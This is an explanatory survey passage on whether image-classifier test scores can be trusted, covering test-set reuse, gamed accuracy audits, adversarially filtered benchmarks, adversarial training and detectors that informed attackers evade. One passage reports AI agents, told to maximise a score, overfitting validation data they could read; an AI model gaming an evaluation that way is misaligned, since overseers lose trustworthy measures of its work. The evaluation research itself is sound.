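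Provenance records list who took each photograph, with what device and when, and every edit since. Some cameras use a standard called C2PA to sign each photograph as they record it, so a later change to the pixels invalidates the signature. The record is only as trustworthy as the people and devices that sign it, and it can't show whether someone altered the scene before the photograph was taken, for example by doctoring a stop sign.

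An evaluator who doesn't trust the source can collect new images independently and test the model again. If the tampering was extreme, a few are enough. The network trained on random labels scores 100% on its altered test set but would get only about one in ten new photographs right. The ordinary network also scores 100% after tampering, but it would have a 99.7% chance of making at least one error on 100 new images. Smaller effects require more images, about 750 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 84.1% to 87.9%.

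A small drop on the new images doesn't prove tampering, because they may be harder. Evaluators can test for this by running several unrelated models on both sets. Harder images should lower every model's score. Images altered to help one model should mostly affect that model, with smaller effects on any others to which the changes transfer.

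## Can test data mislead when nobody has altered it?

A test set can pass every check for tampering and still give a misleading score. The developer may have used the test examples, or scores on them, to build or choose the model, so that the model and the test set are no longer independent. Or whoever built the test set may have picked examples that some model gets wrong, so that they don't represent ordinary inputs.

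### Reusing a test set

A model can come to depend on test examples that its developer has never seen. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that test scores are enough to create this dependence. Once a developer uses the scores to choose a model, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly to that model.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much scores are inflated when developers use the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are picked before training. In each run they trained 30 models with random settings, then compared the model that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a validation set, a separate set of examples reserved for such choices. On CIFAR-10, where they trained 7,200 models, choosing by test score raised the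 reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on average, depending on the network design. That is less than luck alone would add if the models made unrelated mistakes, but real models tend to make many of the same ones. The gains were larger on tasks with little data, reaching 2.8 points on RTE, a set of 2,767 examples that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

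Tuning on the test set distorted rankings mainly when only some of the competing models were tuned that way. Only two of the 40 models overtook a rival when the researchers tuned every model on the test set, compared with 18 when they tuned the model on the test set and its rivals on validation data. The researchers used random search, which ignores earlier results. A developer who uses each score to adjust the next attempt could inflate the test score more.

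Results on new test sets also suggest that reusing a test set does limited harm. According to Fregonara and colleagues, researchers who rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets by the original procedures found that accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Differences between the old and new images explained most of the drop, and the models' accuracy rankings stayed roughly the same.

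Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why reuse does so little damage. Suppose the final model depends on the test examples only through one of M possible messages, from a list fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its score on n examples is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy. Because M is inside a logarithm, a developer can learn a good deal from the test set before this margin becomes large.

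In one experiment, AI agents designed and trained models on their own, learning only whether each new model beat the best one so far. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement. Accounting for all of them widens the margin of error on 5,000 examples only from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On all eight tasks, the agents did at least as well with this feedback as with full scores.

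The same agents overfitted when they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on data they had never seen. Bertran and colleagues had made overfitting easier on several tasks, for example by using fewer validation examples, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work. Still, the result suggests that access to the examples carries a much greater risk of overfitting than access to scores.

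### Detecting dependence with adversarial examples

An outside evaluator may have only a finished model and the test set that its developer used. A lower score on a new test set is ambiguous, because the new images may just be harder. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, designed a statistical test that needs no new data. They estimate the model's ordinary error rate a second time, using adversarial versions of the same test images. If the model and the test set are independent, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

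The method uses a rule g that turns each test image x into an image g(x). For photographs, the rule has to meet three conditions:

1. The true label of g(x) is the same as that of x.
2. If the model already gets x wrong, g leaves x unchanged.
3. g(x) is as likely as x to occur as a natural input.

The rule creates new errors, so the error rate on the altered images is too high. To correct for this, Werpachowski and colleagues give each misclassified image x′ the weight

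h(x′) = 1 / (1 + n(x′)),

where n(x′) is the number of other images that g would turn into x′. The new estimate is the sum of the weights of the altered test images that the model gets wrong, divided by the number of test images, m.

For example, suppose there are ten equally likely images and the model misclassifies two, A and B, so its true error rate is 20%. If g turns two correctly classified images into A and none into B, then A comes up 30% of the time and B 10%, so the raw error rate is 40%. Weighting A by 1/3 and B by 1 brings the error rate back to 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 20%.

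The same cancellation happens in general. By the third condition, each of the n images that g turns into x′ is as likely as x′, so the rule multiplies the probability of x′ by 1 + n, and the weight divides it by the same factor. The second condition keeps the original errors in place, so the expected value is the true error rate, as it is for the ordinary test error.

This argument requires the test images to be random draws that had no influence on the model. If the model has memorised them, its test error could be zero even though it misclassifies slightly altered copies. Each misclassified copy adds a positive weight to the second estimate, making it higher than the first.

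To decide whether the gap is too large to be chance, Werpachowski and colleagues compute a difference for every test image:

Tᵢ = h(g(xᵢ)) · [the model gets g(xᵢ) wrong] − [the model gets xᵢ wrong],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. An image that the model gets right both times contributes 0. A new error contributes h, which is at most 1/2, and an old error contributes h − 1, which is zero or negative. If the model and the test set are independent, these contributions cancel on average. The test rejects independence at confidence 1 − δ if the average of the Tᵢ, ignoring its sign, exceeds

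σ√(2 ln(3/δ) / m) + 4.5 ln(3/δ) / m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the Tᵢ. This pairwise test is more sensitive than comparing two separate confidence intervals. If the test set happens to contain many hard images, both estimates go up, and the luck largely cancels in the difference.

### No dependence found on ImageNet's test set

Computing a weight means finding every image that the attack would turn into x′, so Werpachowski and colleagues used small shifts rather than an attack such as PGD. Their rule moves a correctly classified photograph by up to five pixels in each direction and picks the shift that makes the network most confidently wrong. There are only 120 possible shifts to check. ImageNet networks usually take as input a square cut from a larger picture, so moving the square doesn't leave blank edges. The method wouldn't work on CIFAR-10, where the objects are essentially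 centred and a shifted copy is less typical than the original.

As a check, they first applied the method to the 1.27 million images used to train an ImageNet network called VGG16. It rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence, as it should. On the test set, the p-value was 0.96, which is no evidence of dependence. For a second design, ResNet-50, they combined results from 120 separately trained copies and got a p-value of 1.

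The paper notes that the method may have found no dependence because the networks really were independent of the test set, or because it was too weak to detect any. There is reason to take the second explanation seriously, since the method also found no dependence on random samples of training images about as large as the test set, even though the network had trained on every image. The null result is therefore compatible with a fair amount of overfitting.

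A rough calculation also suggests that the method would miss the effects of ordinary reuse. If the Tᵢ have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 50,000 test images must exceed 0.42 percentage points for 95% confidence. That is more than twice the largest inflation Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

The method can work when the dependence is extreme. In an artificial problem with a known distribution, Werpachowski and colleagues trained a linear classifier partly on half of its test data, so that it scored well on the test but was no better than guessing on new data. The method detected this reliably only for a middle range of attack strengths. A rejection on real photographs would also need careful interpretation. If people tend to frame their subjects carefully, a shifted copy is slightly less likely than the original, and the two estimates could differ even for an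 independent model. The rebuilt test sets are better evidence that researchers haven't badly overfitted ImageNet.

### Passing an audit that the developer has already seen

Developers who see only their scores usually gain little from reusing a test set, but a dishonest developer who has the test examples can inflate a score far more. For example, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models trained on public test questions can reach strong leaderboard scores without generalising. With language models, however, training text and test text are often hard to separate.

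*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in a setting where cheating should be hard. Some companies want to prove that a model is accurate while keeping its weights secret. Such a company first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model without revealing it. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reached a certain accuracy on the audit data. The proof reveals nothing else about the model, and customers can later check that they are getting the certified one.

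The certificate can be worthless even when all of this works as designed. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model scored over 99% on audit data that its provider knew in advance but less than 30% on fresh data from the same distribution, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Two standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data regularly found no problem. The main experiments used decision trees on records about people, such as census and credit data, but preliminary experiments suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too.

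They also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these certify accuracy and become vulnerable if the audit data are public, which their descriptions allow. Two others certify fairness, and the sixth certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

A proof of accuracy in these schemes establishes how the model did on one particular data set. That result is evidence about other data only if the audit examples are independent of the model, which the schemes didn't enforce. The cryptography isn't broken, but checking that nobody has changed the model or the audit files doesn't help, because the provider had already fitted the model to those files.

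The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws n fresh examples, and then to prove how the committed model did on them. Suppose the auditor wants a true error rate of at most t and passes any model whose error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that meets the target fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). The same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes.

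With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, both probabilities are below 0.1%. If t is 10%, a model with a true error rate of 10% almost certainly passes, and one with a rate above 14% almost certainly fails. Halving δ at the same confidence requires 40,000 examples.

The auditor can't reuse the sample, because the provider has seen it and could fit the next model to it. The auditor also needs a source of examples like those the model will receive in use, which may be expensive. The remedy is also hard to apply to privacy guarantees, because they concern training data that the provider chose.

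The proof also stops the provider from substituting answers that the committed model didn't give. Without such a proof, an auditor may need to look inside the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that access to a model's internals was decisive for catching substituted answers.

### Test sets made of a model's failures

A test set can also mislead when the model was not trained on any of it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that a network misclassifies. They collected pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They limited how often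 each type of mistake could appear, then chose clear pictures by hand.

For dragonflies, the team began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the team kept 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 images, and the team estimated that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 2.17%. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on the standard test images for the same 200 classes. Both numbers can be correct because the two sets of images were chosen differently. If an evaluator keeps only the images that a model gets wrong, that model scores zero whether it made errors on 1% of the original images or on 50%. A user therefore can't infer from the low score how often the network will be wrong on new photographs of dragonflies.

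### Why rankings depend on the model used for selection

Selecting test images by one model's errors can also change which of two other models looks better. Suppose model A misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 images, and an evaluator uses those 1,000 as a hard test. Model B makes 600 errors on the full set and 500 on the hard test. Model C makes 800 on the full set but only 200 on the hard test, so it looks better than B there despite making more errors overall.

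| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 images | Accuracy on A's 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 94% | 50% |
| C | 92% | 80% |

C beats B by 30 points on the hard test, although C is less accurate overall. A model's score on this test is 1 minus the share of A's errors that the model repeats, so models score higher if they make errors on different examples from A.

An evaluator who also keeps a random sample of the discarded images can correct for this. B gets 98.9% of the other 9,000 images right, and weighting its scores on the kept and discarded images by 10% and 90% gives 94% again. Werpachowski and colleagues' method uses weights for the same reason. This correction isn't possible for ImageNet-A, partly because people chose the final images by hand.

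Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They filtered the evaluation data of four English-language tasks with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right.

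Filtering with stronger models left harder test sets. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full data. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and guessing gets 33%. The rankings also depended on which model did the filtering. Some of this variation was probably noise, since the filtered MNLI scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's place. But noise doesn't explain why nearly every model dropped several places on the set it had filtered itself, and none rose.

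The pattern was similar for ANLI. People wrote its examples while a model answered each attempt, and they had an incentive to make the model fail. That model was RoBERTa-Large in the last two of the three rounds. On those rounds, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored at chance level, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. They describe this evidence as weaker than the evidence about filtering because there were only a few sets of this kind to study.

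The selection effect also makes it harder to compare designs on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, scored 6.1%, while a network of a different type, the vision transformer DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues take such gains as a sign that better designs make models more robust. But part of the transformer's lead may exist only because the images were filtered with a ResNet. Selection can't fully explain the scores, since a modified ResNet-50 reached 14.6%, and AlexNet, an older and quite different network, scored only 1.8%. A second set filtered with a transformer would help show how much of the lead is due to selection.

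### Selecting for bad labels

Choosing test examples that a model gets wrong also selects examples with wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the labels in a data set are wrong and a model gives the true answer 95% of the time. The model disagrees with the recorded label on about 6% of the examples, and about one in six of those disagreements comes from a wrong label. For a model that gives the true answer 99% of the time, about half of the disagreements come from wrong labels. Unless someone checks the labels, labelling mistakes therefore make up a larger share of a test built from models' failures as the models improve.

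Phang and colleagues found signs of this in MNLI and in a similar data set, SNLI, both of which record five annotators' answers for each example. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the annotators agreed about the remaining examples. Some of those examples may be mislabelled, and others may be hard. Others may have more than one reasonable answer, and it makes little sense to score those against a single majority label.

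### What these sets are good for

A test set built from examples that a model got wrong can reveal a weakness that many models share. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. A random sample of ordinary photographs might contain few pictures that expose these associations. Such a test set can also show whether a proposed fix reduces these failures. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, and the best way of varying the training images raised it only to 7.3%. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the model that selected the examples to judge how hard they are.

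These scores are from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models do. Current scores for the leading general-purpose models on ImageNet-A and ANLI are hard to find, so it is unclear how much room for improvement is left. People score an estimated 90% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that differences between the top scores may partly reflect disputed labels.

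## How much does training on adversarial examples help?

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can make an ordinary network misclassify every test image, while the best adversarially trained networks still classify about three-quarters of them correctly. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

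### A maximisation inside a minimisation

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss after the worst allowed change to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside them is the developer's. Each training step handles them in turn:

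1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ and shift the parameters to lower it.

The next step has to attack its images afresh, because the network has changed.

The three-value classifier from earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.5. With ε = 0.1, the worst change moves the frog to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), where it scores −0.15 and is classified as a "truck". One update on this attacked frog, using the log loss and a learning rate of 0.5, changes the weights to about (2.11, −0.87, 0.53) and the bias to −0.23. The attacked frog now scores 0.23, and no change to the original frog within the budget can make the classifier label it a truck. Most of that gain comes from the increase in the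 bias, which raises the score of every input, so in real training the updates on trucks in the batch would lower it again.

Step 4 might not make progress on the whole problem, because changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't smooth and PGD only approximates the worst case, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily anyway.

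Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, so each update took roughly eight times as much computation as usual; with ten steps, it would take roughly 11 times as much. The researchers also needed large networks. Small networks that could learn the task from unaltered images assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. A robust boundary has to go around a small box surrounding each image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the images.

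### Ordinary errors and boundary errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide adversarial risk, which they call robust error, into the same two parts as the earlier formula:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the error rate on unaltered images, and boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right only until an attacker pushes them across the boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

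minimise the average of J(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network, without using the label, if any allowed change to an image alters its output. This pushes the boundary away from the images.

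The parameter β sets the weight of the second term. (Zhang and colleagues use a parameter λ instead, and a smaller λ gives the term more weight.) Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training. With a very large β, the network can achieve the lowest loss by giving the same answer for every input, which no attacker can change.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried several values of β on one CIFAR-10 network. The last column, the gap between the two accuracies, is the boundary error:

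| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 23.99 |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.04 |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.01 |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.41 |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.38 |

Raising β reduced the boundary error, but above β = 3 the extra natural errors outweighed the benefit. The robust accuracies differ by only 0.6 points, little more than one standard error on 10,000 images, so the clearest effect over this range is the 2.1-point loss of clean accuracy. The best β also depends on the network. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which β = 5 gave the highest robust accuracy for a WideResNet, the type of convolutional network that long had the best results in this field.

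TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack later lowered that figure to 53.08%. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work found that TRADES can cause gradient masking under some settings.

### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Every example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Each example also has d weak features, which are random numbers with standard deviation 1 and mean +η for class +1 or −η for class −1. If η = 3/√d, a classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time.

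An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can make the weak features of a +1 example look like those of class −1. With 3,072 weak features, 2η is about 0.11, far too little to flip the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

The conflict arises because an attacked +1 example whose strong feature is right looks just like an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that answers "+1" gets the attacked example right and the unaltered one wrong. Such examples make up 95% of the attacked examples but only 5% of the unaltered ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most pe/(1 − p), however much training data there is. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can't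 exceed 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification. In four image data sets, images of different classes differed by far more than attacks are usually allowed to change an image. If attacks can change an image by at most ε, and any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a rule that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the data set classifies all the images correctly and still does so after any allowed change.

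The separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because samples from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would be separated too. Among 60,000 examples with 3,072 weak features, even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 3 in some feature, about 30 times the attacker's budget. The nearest-image rule works only around images whose labels are already known, and it is hard to learn a rule that also works around new ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. Still, people can classify photographs correctly despite changes of 8/255, which suggests that an accurate and robust way of classifying them exists.

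If so, networks may just need more examples to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) emphasises the amount of training data. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues likewise found that models need more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone, especially when inputs have many dimensions.

Wu and colleagues tested this by mixing CIFAR-10's training images with pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Trained only on real images, their network had 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. A mix with 90% generated images raised both scores by about 17 points, to 94.40% and 73.77%. Much of the apparent conflict between them therefore came from a shortage of data. The network was a vision transformer, which needs a lot of data, so other designs would probably gain less.

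Robust models are still less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, a safer figure is 14.0, which includes only models compared with an ordinary model of the same design. At least one of the other comparisons seems to use an ordinary model's CIFAR-10 accuracy, 95.34%, as its CIFAR-100 baseline. The averages include many older models, but even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

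### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The figures from 2019 to 2024 come from *RobustBench*, and each robust accuracy is either an AutoAttack result or the lowest known value.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.3% | 44.0% | 43.3 |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% | 31.8 |
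| 2019 | Unlabelled extra images | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30.2 |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% | 25.2 |
| 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 |
| 2024 | More and better generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 |
| 2025 | Vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% | 20.8 |

Much of the progress comes from extra data. The 2020 network reached only 57.1% robust accuracy without the extra images. Adding them raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by nearly six.

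Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images for the 2024 entry, and their scaling laws predict a ceiling near 90%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first on RobustBench in June 2026. A month later, Bunzel noted that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, so its rankings may not reflect more recent progress.

Bunzel names a different leader, a network with 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after training to suppress small variations in a network's internal features. RobustBench ranks the same network second, at 73.10%. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack, because RobustBench is meant to record the lowest known accuracy, and *MeanSparse* reports an attack that worked better against its method than standard PGD.

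In 2025, Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. This result doesn't appear in RobustBench's published tables. The model's boundary error is slightly higher than that of the 2024 network, so its whole lead in robust accuracy comes from fewer ordinary errors. Longer training also helped considerably, raising the largest transformer's robust accuracy from 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the training data to 74.97% after 10,000. After 2,000 passes, a smaller transformer led a comparable WideResNet by only 0.6 points, 71.31% to 70.69%, though with a third as many parameters.

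On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, the top entry in RobustBench's table is a transformer with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 had 62.56% clean accuracy and 29.22% robust accuracy. The five best entries are within 1.2 points of one another, so their order is uncertain. The newest entries in the table date from 2024.

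Researchers have also applied adversarial training to large pretrained models such as CLIP, usually by fine-tuning them on adversarial examples. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several such projects, including one that needs no labels and one in which researchers argue for making CLIP's text encoder robust as well as its image encoder. RobustBench's tables cover only classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so they don't include comparable results for these models.

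### Overfitting to the attack

A network can learn to resist the particular attack used in training without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they replaced PGD with the one-step sign method, which takes less computation. When large changes to the images were allowed, the one-step attack produced such a limited range of changes that the network learned to recognise them. The network did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness against PGD. When only small changes are allowed, the two attacks find similar examples, so training with the one-step attack can be enough.

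Training with PGD can also cause robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The network's accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, after 100 passes through the data, and then declined with further training.

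Developers can respond by stopping training early. Wu and colleagues report that the team that set the 2023 record held out 1,024 training images, attacked them after every pass through the training data, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Using the test images to choose the version would inflate the reported robust accuracy.

More data also seems to help. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images without stopping early, and their networks were still better after 10,000 passes than after 2,000.

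### Changes that training left out

The inner maximisation covers only the changes that the developer allows, so the objective does not require the network to resist any others. Adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling natural changes. RobustBench's documentation compares four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the three adversarially trained ones. This may be because fog changes an image smoothly and reduces its contrast, while adversarial training mostly teaches a network to ignore fine detail.

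Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, an ordinary network scored 73.46% and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 82.82%, although extra training data probably explains part of that gain. The same team's network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 88.23%. The best score, 92.78%, came from a method based on compressing networks.

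## Can altered inputs be detected or cleaned?

Unlike adversarial training, which changes the classifier, some defences act only on its inputs. They either reject images that seem altered or try to remove the alterations before classification. Both appeal to evaluators, who usually can't retrain the model they are testing. These defences often work when attackers don't know about them, but much less well otherwise.

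### What detectors measure

A detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The developer usually sets the threshold on unaltered images, for example so that 5% of them cause false alarms. Detectors differ mainly in the score:

- A second network, trained on both unaltered and adversarial images, estimates how likely an image is to be adversarial. Its input can be the image itself or the activity in the classifier's inner layers.
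- A principal component test measures how much an image varies in directions where ordinary images hardly vary.
- A density test measures how close the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer is to the activity for training images of the predicted class.
- A dropout test runs the classifier about 30 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

A set-level test compares a batch of images with a batch known to be clean and estimates whether both come from the same distribution.

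### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used their own minimum-norm attack without regard to the detector. Then they assumed an attacker who knew all the detector's parameters and could add a penalty for being caught:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · (g(x + δ) + h(x + δ)).

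Here g is the penalty from their original attack for missing the target class, and h is positive when the detector would flag the input. Gradient descent can lower both together.

When the detector is a second network, an attacker can merge it with a ten-class classifier by adding an eleventh class, "altered". The score for "altered" is (d + 1) times the highest ordinary class score, where d is the detector's output and is positive for an alarm. If the highest ordinary score is 8, "altered" scores 12 and wins when d is 0.5, but scores 4 and loses when d is −0.5. An ordinary targeted attack that makes a wrong class win in the merged network therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

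The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| What the detector uses | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Second network on the image | 70% caught, with 40% false alarms | succeeds with changes less than 5% larger |
| Second network on inner layers | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | succeeds with changes 34% larger |
| Principal components of the image | no detectable difference | not needed |
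| Density in the last hidden layer | altered copy looks more typical than the original 80% of the time | not needed |
| Dropout | 95% caught | succeeds with changes about five times as large |
| Set-level test | no difference found, even with 10,000 images | not needed |

Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection against the fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. The principal component test had looked effective on handwritten digits because attacks tended to slightly brighten the border pixels, which are almost always black in those images. An attacker can evade the test by leaving those pixels unchanged.

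The dropout test was the hardest to evade. It still detected 60% of the altered images from the first attack designed to evade it, because the detector's score was hard to optimise by gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many randomised copies of the classifier at once, and 98% of the altered images evaded detection. On CIFAR-10, people still couldn't see the changes.

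### Is detection easier than classification?

Recognising that an image is suspicious sounds easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector is robust around an image x up to a distance ε. This means that it accepts x with the right label and that, for every other image within ε, it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. We can use it to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

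1. Run the detector on the input, which lies within ε/2 of x. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that causes no alarm, and use the label the detector gives that image.

The search must succeed, because x itself is close enough. Any image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must be right.

Nobody could run this search on a real network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation does, so a detector that works at ε should be about as surprising as a classifier that works at ε/2. The published results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, when the best known classifier had 30%. The results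 for 12 of 14 detectors implied similarly large improvements over the best classifiers of the time. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

The theorem still leaves detectors some advantage, since doubling the perturbation budget matters in practice. It also concerns only the worst possible attack, so a detector could still catch an attacker who made no effort to evade it.

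More recent work trains the detector against attacks on itself. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a copy of the classifier to correctly label adversarial images that fool the original and also challenge the copy. After training, the detector raises an alarm if the copy gives a low probability to the class the original predicts.

On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, this detector caught 39% of the images made to evade it. Four older scores caught less than 1% when attacked in the same way. Almost all of the gain came from training on attacks, so the method is essentially adversarial training applied to a second network. The detector caught only 3% of images from an ℓ2 attack that it hadn't trained on. That attack allowed changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.0, compared with at most 1.74 for an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, so the larger changes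 may explain part of the failure.

This design is also poorly suited to finding hypocritical examples, which are altered to make the classifier give the true label. A good copy would produce the same label, so the detector would raise no alarm. The studies above all tested images that cause errors, so their detection rates may not apply to images altered to inflate a score.

### Blurring, compression and noise

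Cleaning methods alter every input to try to destroy any perturbation. The simplest is to blur the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, blurring corrected 80% of the adversarial images that only just crossed the decision boundary. But averaging is the same kind of operation a convolutional network performs, so an attacker can treat the blur as an extra first layer. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network this way, they needed no larger changes than they had without the blur.

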